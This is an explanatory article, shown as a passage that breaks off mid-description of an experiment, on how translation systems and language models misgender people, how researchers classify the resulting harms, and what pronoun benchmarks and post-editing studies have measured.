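# Harms of misgendering by language technology: the cost of correction and the invisibility of non-binary people

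## What misgendering by a machine is, and how its harms are classified

Misgendering is referring to a person with gendered words that do not match that person's gender identity. People do it to one another, and so does software that writes about people, such as translation systems, chatbots, summarizers and online forms. Translation is the plainest case. Suppose a woman writes the first line of her professional biography in English, "I was born in Leeds and became a researcher", and pastes it into a translation system to get Italian. The English line does not mark her gender, but the Italian marks it three times, and the system returns what a man would write, *Sono nato a Leeds e sono diventato ricercatore*. To correct this, she has to change *nato* to *nata*, *diventato* to *diventata* and *ricercatore* to *ricercatrice*, and then check the rest of the text. If her Italian is weak, she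 may not notice that anything needs changing.

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment that the feminine versions of machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to edit as the masculine ones. The correction cost is the time, edits, attention or money that such repairs take. It comes from the masculine default, the tendency of systems to output masculine forms when a text leaves gender unstated, and sometimes even when the text states it. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, recounts how the historian of science Londa Schiebinger used a commercial system to translate an interview she had given. The text mentioned several times that she was a woman, but the translation kept calling her "he".

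### Gender in people and gender in words

Gender identity is how a person experiences their own gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from gender expression (hair, clothing, mannerisms) and from sex (bodily characteristics), because the three do not always match in the way people expect. Non-binary is an umbrella term for gender identities other than exclusively man or woman.

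Words have genders of their own, of several sorts. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of software that works out which words in a text refer to the same person, take them apart:

- Grammatical gender sorts nouns by the agreement they require from the words around them. The moon is masculine in German and feminine in French, and nobody concludes anything about the moon. With nouns for people, though, the grammatical class mostly follows the gender of the person, which is why the Italian biography can come out wrong.
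- Referential gender appears when an expression picks out somebody in particular and marks their gender, as "he" and "she" do.
- Lexical gender belongs to the vocabulary itself: "mother", "Mr". It needs no actual person. In "Every son loves his parents" there is no particular son, yet the word "son" still calls for "his".
- Social gender is a matter of expectation. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although neither noun marks gender in English.

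Languages differ in how much they require a speaker to specify gender. Savoldi and colleagues compare "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" in three types of language. Turkish uses one sentence for both, *O iyi bir arkadaş*, while English changes the pronoun and Spanish changes the pronoun, article, adjective and noun. A translator working from Turkish into Spanish therefore has to add information that the original lacks. Human translators face the same problem as machines when the source doesn't specify gender. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook a man or a woman.

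A system cannot reliably infer a person's gender identity from their pronouns, or their pronouns from their identity. Not all non-binary people use "they", and some people who use "they" are not non-binary. Trans and non-binary people also use "he" and "she". As Dev and colleagues describe, a person may use several sets of pronouns, accept "she" at work and use "they" everywhere else, or prefer no pronouns at all. They surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI: sixteen used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe", and six of the 19 used more than one set. Cao and Daumé add that some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

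Singular "they" refers to one person, as in "Sam left early because they had a train to catch." A neopronoun is a newer third-person pronoun used instead of "he", "she" or "they", as in "Sam left early because xe had a train to catch, and xe forgot xyr coat." Cao and Daumé trace neopronouns in English back to at least the 1970s. In Spanish, the endings of other words would still mark a gender even with a new pronoun, so speakers who want a neutral sentence have had to create new endings too, as in *Elle es une buene amigue*.

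### Misgendering, gendering and erasure

Dev and colleagues define misgendering as addressing someone, by accident or on purpose, with a gendered term that does not match their gender identity. Their definition includes misgendering oneself. For example, a form that accepts only "male" or "female" makes a non-binary user enter something false about themselves. The definition is not limited to trans and non-binary people, and Cao and Daumé explicitly say that misgendering is also a problem for people who are not trans. The biography example does not depend on the woman being trans.

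Gendering is assigning a gender to a person when the text gives no evidence of one. Cao and Daumé, who take the word from the writer Julia Serano, give the example of a patient who hears that a nurse is coming and expects a woman. Translation systems do something comparable when they translate from languages such as Bengali, whose pronouns do not mark gender. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes English translations that often turn nurses into women and engineers into men.

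If a man had written the line about Leeds, the system would have gendered him without misgendering him. *Sono nato* would have been correct, though the system had no more reason to output it for him than for her. Schiebinger's interview is the reverse case, because the text contained evidence of her gender and the pronouns were still wrong. An evaluation that counts only wrong words will therefore miss lucky guesses, while a rule against guessing would not have prevented the errors in Schiebinger's interview.

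Dev and colleagues define erasure as the invalidation or obscuring of non-binary identities, whether or not anyone intends it. One of their examples is Genderify, a service that offered to identify a person's gender from a name, email address or username, but had only two possible answers. Erasure can happen without a single wrong pronoun, because leaving a group out of the text, the labels or the categories is enough. Dev and colleagues also describe a cycle in which systems trained on text with few non-binary people help to produce more such text. Savoldi and colleagues use a wider category, under-representation, which covers systems that lack neutral forms as well as systems that turn most of the women in a text into men. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define erasure more broadly still, as language that presents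 a social hierarchy as simpler than it is, or the people in it as more alike than they are. A form with only two gender options fits that definition, and arguably so does a translation in which every researcher is a man.

### Allocational and representational harm

Most research in this area divides harms into allocational and representational, a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Crawford presented it to a larger audience in a keynote at a machine-learning conference the same year. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions that later work tends to repeat. Allocational (or "allocative") harm arises when a system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises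 when a system shows some groups in a less favorable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognize that they exist.

Blodgett and colleagues used these definitions to review 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that many never explained what was bad about the behavior they measured. About a third gave no moral reason. The review quotes a translation paper whose objection to skewed training data is that it leads to identifiable errors, which is a reason to fix any bug. Thirty papers named allocational harm as one of their motives, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers found a stereotype inside a system and pointed to a later effect, usually on résumé filtering, that nobody had measured.

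They demanded that researchers state why a behavior is harmful, in what ways, and to whom. They also asked researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, even when they don't lead to consequences such as a lost job.

In the biography example, the system outputs masculine forms for a first-person sentence that marks no gender. This harms the user, a woman, who loses time correcting the translation. It also makes women in general slightly less visible if Italian readers encounter fewer female researchers than there are. Calling the translation "biased" does not distinguish the first harm, which is about the fair distribution of effort, from the second, which is about the standing of a group.

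### Translation as a resource

The complaint about standing is plainly representational. The complaint about effort looks allocational, except that nobody has refused the woman a loan or a job. Savoldi and colleagues argued in their 2021 review that it is allocational all the same:

1. A system does allocational harm when it allocates or withholds opportunities or resources to certain groups. (This is Crawford's definition.)
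2. The general public uses machine translation, so a translation service is a resource in its own right.
3. A system that puts women into the masculine gives worse output to women who write about themselves than to men who do so.
4. So the representational harm "can directly imply" an allocational one, in the form of a gap in the quality of the service.

Their illustration is a woman translating her own biography, who needs "additional energy and time to revise wrong masculine references".

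The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. In the standard examples of allocational harm, a system decides who gets something. For example, a bank's software scores applicants, and some are refused credit. A translation system is itself the thing people get, and it doesn't decide who gets it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Barocas and Wallach from the original four, says that language systems seldom allocate opportunities or resources, and so cause allocational harm less readily. By contrast, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) includes services, along with resources and opportunities, among the things a system can distribute inequitably, which makes step 2 true by definition.

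The later paper, *What the Harm?* by Savoldi and colleagues, says that if one regards translation as a resource, representational disparities "might directly imply" allocational harm. This conditional wording seems more defensible. The reasoning holds if "resource" includes the quality of a tool, but then any product that works less well for one group, such as a voice assistant or a soap dispenser, also does allocational harm. That may be right. The harm to the woman is the same under either reading, but the broader reading makes "allocational" a less specific term.

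The argument also applies only to people who use the system. Suppose a conference organizer translates the biography and prints it in the program. The organizer received the poor service and the woman spent no time on the translation, but she appears in print as a man. Cao and Daumé list users and the people written about as separate parties for this sort of reason.

Giving effort its own category of harm avoids having to settle what counts as a resource. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system performs disproportionately badly for people of a certain identity. It takes the form of alienation (the frustration of using something evidently made for someone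 else), increased labor, or loss of the service's benefits.

Increased labor is the extra time or effort that members of some groups must put in before a product works as well for them as it does for others. That describes the work of correcting the biography almost exactly. Shelby and colleagues draw their evidence from speech recognition rather than translation. One study found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people reported changing how they talk to be understood. Applying the category to gendered language therefore extends it, though easily. Loss of benefit may fit a non-binary author's case better. A woman or man who is misgendered can correct the Italian sentence by changing its endings, but Italian has no standard ending for an author whom neither the masculine nor the feminine describes.

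### Where the division becomes unclear

The same three words in the biography can cause both kinds of harm or only one. If the woman corrects everything before anyone else reads it, she spends time on the corrections, but no reader takes her for a man. If she never notices the errors, she loses no time, but Italian readers take her for another male researcher.

Researchers who agree about such cases still classify them differently. Blodgett and colleagues put differences in performance between groups under representational harm. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) calls lower accuracy for one gender "allocation bias", and adds that a mistranslated female mechanic shows both representational and allocation bias. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024), on systems that offer one translation where several are valid, names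 representational and quality-of-service harm but not allocation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* has a separate heading, "capability fairness", for gaps in performance on any task, partly because such gaps are easier to test than real-world outcomes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of the measures used in AI ethics evaluations, linked 104 measures to representational harm and 198 to allocative harm, and noted that many fit more than one type. It found disparities between groups under both headings and under quality of service, so such counts depend heavily on who classifies the measures.

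The type of harm can also depend on where the software is used. In the examples that Dev and colleagues collected from their survey, software that links "he" or "she" to a non-binary person who uses neither does representational harm. When the same software is part of an automated system for signing leases and fills in "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they", the example appears under allocational harm.

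The harm to the individual is also difficult to classify. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms affect the standing of a group, and so all of its members, rather than specific people. Most people, however, understand misgendering as something that happens to a particular person. On this strict account, whatever the woman feels on reading *nato* is not part of the representational harm and has to be classified separately. Shelby and colleagues list misgendering both under erasure, which is representational, and under damage to health and well-being, which is interpersonal. They acknowledge "gray areas within and across harm categories".

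Corvi and colleagues, a Microsoft Research team that again includes Wallach, try to avoid this problem by classifying the effects of an output instead of the output itself. An effect is representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. It is allocation or quality-of-service harm when it enacts the hierarchy by distributing power, status, resources or opportunities along its lines. A single output can have any number of effects, so nobody has to decide which kind of error *ricercatore* is. It helps to entrench the idea that researchers are men, and it enacts the same hierarchy by leaving the editing to the woman. The scheme is tidier than its predecessors, but while the time spent editing can be measured, it is much harder to observe how far one masculine noun entrenches anything.

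## How language systems come to misgender, and how often they do

A language model writes by using the text so far to assign a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, then outputting one of the more likely ones. Nobody programs in a list of who uses which pronoun, so whether the model writes "she" or "xe" about a person called Sam depends on what the text so far contains about Sam and on the text its developers trained it on. Problems with either can lead it to misgender Sam.

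### Too few examples to learn from

The oldest explanation is that some pronouns rarely appear in training text. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the March 2021 English Wikipedia. Among 4.5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), they found over 15 million instances of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they". "Xe" appeared about 4,500 times, mostly as the name of an organization, and "ze" about 7,400 times, mostly as a Polish word. A large share of the instances of "they" were plural, so the count for "they" overstates how often the text referred to individuals who use that pronoun.

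They then looked at what two older systems had learned from such text. GloVe, a method from 2014, represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. In a version trained on Wikipedia, the closest words to "he" included "his", "man" and "himself". The closest words to "xe" were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py", so GloVe represented "xe" as if it were an abbreviation.

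BERT, a later model, computes a word's vector from the surrounding sentence, so in principle it could pick up an unfamiliar pronoun from context. Dev and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences. The first contained a possessive pronoun, as in "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment", and the second had a gap where the matching pronoun, here "xe", belonged. They used 919 names not strongly associated with either men or women. BERT's top choice was right for 86% of the "he" items, 79% of the "she" items, 52% of the "they" items, and none of the "xe" or "ze" items.

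The zeros occurred because BERT's vocabulary did not contain "xe" or "ze" as whole words. It did contain "they", so the low score for that pronoun needs another explanation. In a further test, the researchers hid a pronoun in a passage and trained BERT to classify it as singular or plural from the rest of the text. One version was trained on passages with "he" and passages with plural "they", the other on passages with singular "they" and passages with plural "they". On new passages, all of them plural, the version trained with "he" was right 83% of the time and the version trained with singular "they" 68%. People who use "they" thus face a different problem from people who use "xe", because their pronoun is common but much of the text that contains it is about groups.

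### How a tokenizer cuts up "xem"

Scarcity also does damage at an earlier stage, before anyone trains the model itself. Models do not take in whole words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first divides the text into tokens, and most large models use a method called byte-pair encoding to decide what the tokens are. The method works through a large sample of text:

1. Start with single characters as the only tokens.
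2. Find the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often, and merge them into a new token.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a size fixed in advance.

"Her" is so frequent in English that its three letters soon end up in one token. "Xem" is so rare that its letters never do, and the tokenizer has to build it out of smaller pieces. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, were the first to connect this step with misgendering. They set out how a tokenizer of this kind divides the forms of each pronoun:

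| Form | "He" | "Xe" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | xe |
| Object | him | x + em |
| Possessive before a noun | his | x + ir |
| Possessive standing alone | his | x + irs |
| Reflexive | him + self | x + ir + self |

The tokenizer needed an average of 1.20 tokens for a form of "he" or "she" and 1.87 for a form of a neopronoun. But it keeps "xe" as a single token, so a system might write correct sentences about a person who uses "xe" as long as that person is the grammatical subject.

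The pieces cause problems because they also appear in other words. The vector for "em" reflects every word in which that fragment appears, and the model has to infer from context that "x" followed by "em" is the object form of a pronoun. Ovalle and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, could do this, using sentences that declare a person's pronouns and then leave a gap for one. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose correctly for 97% of the "he" items, 72% of the "she" items and 0.7% of the "xe" items. A model twenty times larger scored 78%, 67% and 0.3%, so size alone did not help, at least in that range.

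They also tested the models on ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, with a stray "the" or "these" in front of the pronoun. The largest model gave an ungrammatical version the highest probability in 93% of the "xe" items, compared with 4% of the "he" items. It had evidently not learned that "xe" is a pronoun.

This shows only that rare pronouns are split into several tokens and also get bad scores. Rarity alone could be causing the bad scores. To separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity, Ovalle and colleagues took several hundred thousand Wikipedia biographies and changed the pronouns in a tenth of them to "xe". They trained the smallest model further on this same text twice, once with the original tokenizer and once with a tokenizer that had a whole token for each form of "xe". Accuracy on "xe" rose to 14% with the original tokenizer and to 38% with the new one. Ungrammatical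 choices stayed at 89% with the original tokenizer but fell to 27% with the new one.

This is good evidence that splitting does harm of its own, though enough training can probably overcome that harm. Ovalle and colleagues list GPT-4 and Claude among the models that use byte-pair encoding, and in the next tests, later versions of both get nearly every neopronoun right when the text declares it.

### Declared pronouns

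*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tests whether language models use a person's pronouns correctly when they don't have to guess them. Each item states the pronouns ("Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself") and follows with a sentence about Aamari in which one pronoun is missing. The items cover all five grammatical forms and a range of masculine, feminine and unisex names. On average, models of the time filled the gap correctly for 75.9% of the "he" and "she" items, 31.0% of the "they" items and 7.6% of the neopronoun items.

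Hossain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Neopronouns are scarce in the training text, and the models have memorized which pronouns usually go with which names, so a familiar name can outweigh the declaration. Worked examples in the prompt raised neopronoun accuracy to between 45% and 65%, with little further gain after six. But for LLaMA-7B, two examples lowered the score on "they" from 92.5% to 66.1%. This would be odd if the model had been using the declarations, so much of the original score may have come from a tendency to answer "they" regardless.

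In the same year, Anaelia Ovalle and another group of colleagues published TANGO, which tests free writing, a more common use of chatbots than filling gaps. The model continues a text from a sentence that introduces somebody with a pronoun, such as an actor called Casey who is known for "their" roles. Some prompts give a name and others only a description, like a cellist in the writer's orchestra. Models also had trouble using neopronouns consistently in this test, and often put "the" or "a" in front of them. This error prompted the test with ungrammatical sentences in *Tokenization Matters*.

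Two years later the picture had changed a great deal. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, extended the *MISGENDERED* test and ran it on five models as they stood in July 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the eleven pronouns, without worked examples:

| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
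| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

GPT-4o is now almost as accurate with rare pronouns as with common ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better on "xe" than on "he". The two Qwen models still do worse on rare pronouns, and their errors are concentrated in the rarer grammatical forms. Qwen-Turbo correctly filled 91% of the gaps that needed a subject pronoun, but only 34% of those that needed a standalone possessive like "hers".

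DeepSeek-V3 failed on "he" four times out of five, which is strange for a model that writes fluent English. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 77.9% on "he" and 92.6% on "xe". Tang and colleagues suspect that its training included too little English, but given this improvement, it seems more likely that the model had not identified what kind of answer the testers wanted. Low scores in the older tests may have the same cause.

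Tang and colleagues added a reverse test, in which the model reads a sentence that uses a pronoun such as "xe" for a named person and must say whether that person is male, female or non-binary. GPT-4o was almost always right. When a feminine name came with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time, so the name still strongly influenced its answers. The answer key is questionable, though, because it treats "he" as proof that someone is male and "xe" as proof that someone is non-binary, and pronouns do not prove gender identity. It would penalize a model for expressing uncertainty about a feminine name with "he", even though that uncertainty is reasonable.

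### When a second person appears

All of these tests involve one person at a time. That makes them easier than they look, because a model can pass by copying the only pronoun in sight. In 2024 Vagrant Gautam and colleagues published RUFF, a set of more than five million short English passages that can include somebody else. A passage in the style of RUFF might go like this:

*The plumber mentioned that they had a cold. The tenant was cheerful because she had slept well. The plumber said that ___ would need an hour.*

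The answer is "they", and human readers almost never get such items wrong, but models do. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in RUFF is highest for "he", followed by "she", "they" and "xe", even when only one person is mentioned. Adding a single sentence about a second person lowers accuracy by 34%.

In the passage about the plumber, the wrong answer "she" would mean that the model had repeated the most recent pronoun, and "he" would mean that it had followed the stereotype of plumbers. Trinley and colleagues tested which of these processes occur inside a model, and whether there is also a third, correct one that links "plumber" to "they". They ran a model on two different passages, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as expected under each explanation.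 They found all three processes in the six open models they examined this way.

They then combined the three in a simple weighted formula and tested how well it reproduced the answers of ten models. The match was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 would be perfect. For nearly all the models, the formula fit worst when they removed both recency and stereotype. Removing the correct process often made no difference, and for some models it improved the fit.

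The processes also compete. In Qwen2.5-7B, Trinley and colleagues switched off a single attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) that helped to copy recent pronouns. Accuracy on 50 test passages rose from 46% to 90%. The model already had the information about the first person in the passage, but the copying had overridden it. In other models, a similar operation lowered accuracy.

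*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. The trained versions were more accurate on all six sets of questions, by an average of 31% relative to the original models. In one output, the model expressed uncertainty about how to use the pronouns "ae/aer/aer", compared them with "him" and "them", and correctly arrived at "aer".

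Part of the gain has little to do with reasoning, because five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, and the new training taught them to give a usable answer. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, already followed instructions, and its scores on *MISGENDERED* and on the one-person RUFF passages fell. On passages with two people, the reasoning models did only slightly better than choosing at random between the two people's pronouns.

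German is a useful test of this because it marks a person's gender in more places. A female vet is *die Tierärztin*, with a feminine article and a feminine noun, so every mention of her signals that the pronoun should be *sie*. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) built a German counterpart to RUFF with masculine *er*, feminine *sie* and two neopronouns, *xier* and *en*. They paired the neopronouns with two gender-neutral systems of articles and nouns, which include forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*. Three human annotators filled in 600 of the passages without a mistake.

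Even with the extra reminders, introducing a second person sharply lowered accuracy in the seven models tested. With one intervening sentence, the models repeated the second person's pronoun in 57% to 86% of their errors. Averaged over passages with up to five intervening sentences, they were right 67% of the time for *er*, 63% for *sie*, 67% for *xier* and 23% for *en*. The difference between *er* and *sie* was not statistically significant, whereas in English, models do reliably better with "he" than with "she". Mewes and colleagues attribute this to the gender marking on the nouns. The score for *xier* is surprisingly high, but it varied greatly across models and passages.

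All the results on texts that mention a second person come from open models released by early 2025, and the German results include no chat or reasoning models. These results don't show how the large commercial systems of late 2026 handle paragraphs about two people, which are very common.

### Languages that force a choice

In the tests so far, the text specifies the right pronoun. Other text often doesn't, but a language like Italian or German still pushes the system to pick a gender, as with the biography. The system tends to pick the gender that was most probable in its training text.

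GRUFF tests how strong this pull is. Mewes and colleagues gave the models a single sentence with a gap for the pronoun and no introduction, so the article and noun were the only clue. When those were masculine or feminine, the models almost always picked the matching pronoun. When they were gender-neutral, the models scored close to zero, even though the researchers accepted either neopronoun as correct. Their top choice was still *er* or *sie*. Most of the models could repeat *xier* once an introductory sentence contained it.

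Gender marking therefore makes it easier for a model to stay consistent about someone whose gender the text has made clear, but harder to avoid assigning a gender to everyone else.

Job stereotypes had less influence in German than one might expect. The models sometimes used a pronoun that contradicted the article and noun, such as a masculine pronoun for a female chef. But they also leaned toward feminine pronouns for stockbrokers, and the affected jobs varied by grammatical case and by model. Stereotypes can have more influence in translation from languages with genderless pronouns, where no article or noun indicates the person's gender, as in the Bengali sentences about nurses and engineers.

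Ovalle and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Marco Gaido and others, which found that tokenization, the way a system splits up words, can also worsen gender bias in speech translation.

### Rewriting ordinary texts

Templates about plumbers and cellists help isolate causes, but they reveal little about how often a person will encounter misgendering. *ProText*, by four Apple researchers (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to everyday use. The researchers had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words, with slang, sarcasm, emojis and typing errors. In each text, the writer refers to a person by a name, an occupation, a title or a family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun, as instructed.

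Kotek and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier. They counted an error when the new version contained a gendered pronoun that the original lacked, or changed the gender of a noun or pronoun. A program counted these errors, with checks by hand. Neither prompt asked the models to preserve pronouns, and such an instruction might have lowered the count.

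The models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases when the original text used "he" or "she", but errors were common when it used "they" or no pronoun. The pronouns the models invented followed stereotypes, with "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. When the noun suggested no gender, as with "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

In one text, the writer and a quoted colleague both refer to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout. GPT-4o's version changes "they" to "she" in the narration but keeps "they" in the quotation. Another text uses no pronoun for a social worker, who becomes a "nice lady" in Gemini's comic version.

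Errors were most frequent with titles and family terms, many of which are themselves gendered. If a text mentions "Mrs. Thompson" and never uses a pronoun, a rewrite with "she" counts as an error, though most readers would take "Mrs." as evidence for "she". (It is weaker evidence than the "they" that the writer chose for her in the example above.) The results for names and occupations, where error rates were lower, are a better guide to gendering in the strict sense. The count can also miss errors, because it accepts a change from "she" to "they" as correct. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that this change can itself misgender somebody who has asked for "she".

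About 2% of the data contained errors that the main count did not include. Singular "they" again became plural, so one bad journalist turned into "journalists" and a roofer who came to look at an attic turned into "these guys". When a man called Eli cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman. A writer who complained about a park warden while out hunting was referred to as "himself".

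Kotek and colleagues collected these outputs in late April 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations of models, so the rates may well have changed. The contrast between the two conditions is more likely to last than the exact numbers, because it does not depend on rare words. GPT-4o scored 98% on declared "they" in the test by Tang and colleagues, but it replaced "they" with "she" in a short message about Mrs. Thompson. A model can use a pronoun correctly when tested on it and still fail to keep it when the task is about something else.

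### Whether the tests agree

That mismatch between two tests of the same model raises the question of what such tests measure. These tests come in two main types. In a probability-based test, researchers write a sentence with a gap for the pronoun, fill the gap with each candidate, and have the model compute the probability of each version. The most probable version counts as the model's answer. RUFF and GRUFF work this way, as did the original *MISGENDERED*. In a generation-based test such as TANGO, the model writes freely, and researchers check which pronouns it uses.

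The two types of test may disagree, even though a model should tend to write what it rates as probable. A model may assign a higher probability to "Xe rarely showed any emotion" than to the same sentence with "he" and still never write either one on its own. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked for agreement in *Agree to Disagree?* by converting each test into the other type. They cut the gap sentences off just before the gap and let the model continue. For TANGO, they blanked out a pronoun in the model's own continuation and computed the probability of each alternative. They used six open models and the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

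The two types of test gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". For the items from *MISGENDERED*, the correlation between the two sets of results was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. The tests can still agree on about 80% of items overall, because two tests that a model mostly passes will often agree by chance.

Suppose that a model goes through 100 items in both types of test and gets 90 right in each. If the two tests had nothing to do with each other, the results would look like this:

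| | Right in the generation test | Wrong in the generation test |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the probability test | 81 | 9 |
| Wrong in the probability test | 9 | 1 |

The tests agree on 81 + 1 = 82 items out of 100. Subramonian and colleagues measured the correlation with Matthews's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the agreements with the disagreements:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{81 \times 1 - 9 \times 9}{\sqrt{90 \times 10 \times 90 \times 10}} = 0$$

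In this invented case, one in ten items in each row of the table goes wrong in free writing, so an item that the model fails in the probability test is no more likely than any other to go wrong there. The test would still give a fair idea of the overall error rate, but it would not help identify which sentences, names or people the model gets wrong.

The correlations were much stronger for TANGO, between about 0.4 and 0.76. Its probability test used sentences the model itself had written, which supports the suspicion that these models would hardly ever produce sentences like the *MISGENDERED* and RUFF templates. A template score therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a chatbot will misgender someone. Templates are still useful when tight control matters more than realism. Mewes and colleagues chose a probability-based test for this reason, because they wanted to know what a model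 has learned about German grammar.

Free writing is harder to score. The usual shortcut, which goes back to TANGO, is a program that checks whether the first pronoun in the output is the right one. TANGO found that this agreed well with human judgment. Subramonian and colleagues tried it on continuations of *MISGENDERED* and RUFF items, where two of them also read 2,400 outputs, and found it less reliable. Sometimes the first pronoun was right but a later one was wrong, and sometimes the first pronoun referred to another person in the story. The two readers agreed with each other on 96% of a shared sample, and for many of the models the program agreed with them less often than that. In translation, too, automatic scores are a weak guide to how much work people put into corrections.

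The reading also showed that models often avoided pronouns and repeated the person's name or job instead. OLMo-2-13B did this a good deal. Llama-3.1-70B did it especially for "xe" but used the other pronouns correctly, so people who use "he" got normal prose. The program scores text without pronouns as a success because it contains no wrong ones, so a model that never writes "xe" can get a perfect score.

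Misgendering also appeared in nouns. When a prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", some models called Elizabeth a girl in the text they generated. Such words were more common with the *MISGENDERED* items, which contain names, than with the RUFF items, which contain only occupations. Subramonian and colleagues do not count every case as an error, because a person who uses "he" may be happy with "girl", and only that person could say whether the word is wrong.

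They recommend that developers test a system the way people will use it, so a chatbot has to pass a test of free writing. Of the tests above, *ProText* comes closest to this, and its rules do cover nouns such as "lady". But it too counts a rewrite that drops every pronoun as correct.

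## The cost of correcting masculine defaults in translation

Error rates measure how often a system gets someone's gender wrong, but not how much work it takes to correct the mistakes. Translation researchers long assumed that this work was considerable without measuring it. In April 2024, Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language technology and found 105 papers on gender in machine translation. In 81 of them, no people took part in assessing the bias. In another 18, people (often linguists) graded the output. Only six asked potential users what they thought or involved them in the research. The experiment that followed, *What the Harm?*, appears to be the first to measure the effort people spend correcting gender in a translation.

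### What counts as effort

Correcting a machine translation by hand is called post-editing. Researchers usually divide the effort it takes into three kinds, following a 2001 book by the translation scholar Hans Krings. Temporal effort is the time a person spends, technical effort is the changes they make to the text, and cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to find a problem and decide what to do about it.

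Editing software can record the time. For technical effort, the usual measure is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate:

$$\text{HTER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{number of words in the corrected text}}$$

An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a group of words. In the biography from Leeds, a woman has to replace three words, and the corrected Italian has eight, so the HTER is 37.5. For a man it is 0. The measure is crude because changing the last letter of *nato* counts as much as replacing *ricercatore* with *ricercatrice*, and hesitating over a word but leaving it unchanged doesn't count at all.

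HTER also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialized translation, found that scores differed by more than 10 points between translators and experts in language technology. The experts changed more, perhaps because the translators knew the usual guidelines for post-editing. If one group had corrected texts into the feminine and another into the masculine, a gap between them could have reflected only their editing habits.

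Cognitive effort is the hardest to measure because researchers have to infer it, often from where people look and for how long. *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors' Cognition* (2026) pooled 19 eye-tracking studies. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) used eye tracking to compare 25 professionals and 27 students post-editing translations from English into Spanish. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took or in how long their eyes rested on one spot. Savoldi and colleagues measured time and edits, so their results reflect cognitive effort only to the extent that it adds time.

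### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted to reproduce the situation of someone who translates a text about themselves and then has to correct it. They took English sentences from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks and had Google Translate put them into Italian, Spanish or German. Every sentence referred to at least one person whose gender the translation had to mark. There were three types of source text, with 250 sentences in each sample:

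- Ambiguous biographies, such as a sentence saying that Hatoyama worked as an assistant professor.
- Ambiguous first-person sentences from talks, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".
- Unambiguous biographies, which existed in two versions, one with "she" and one with "he".

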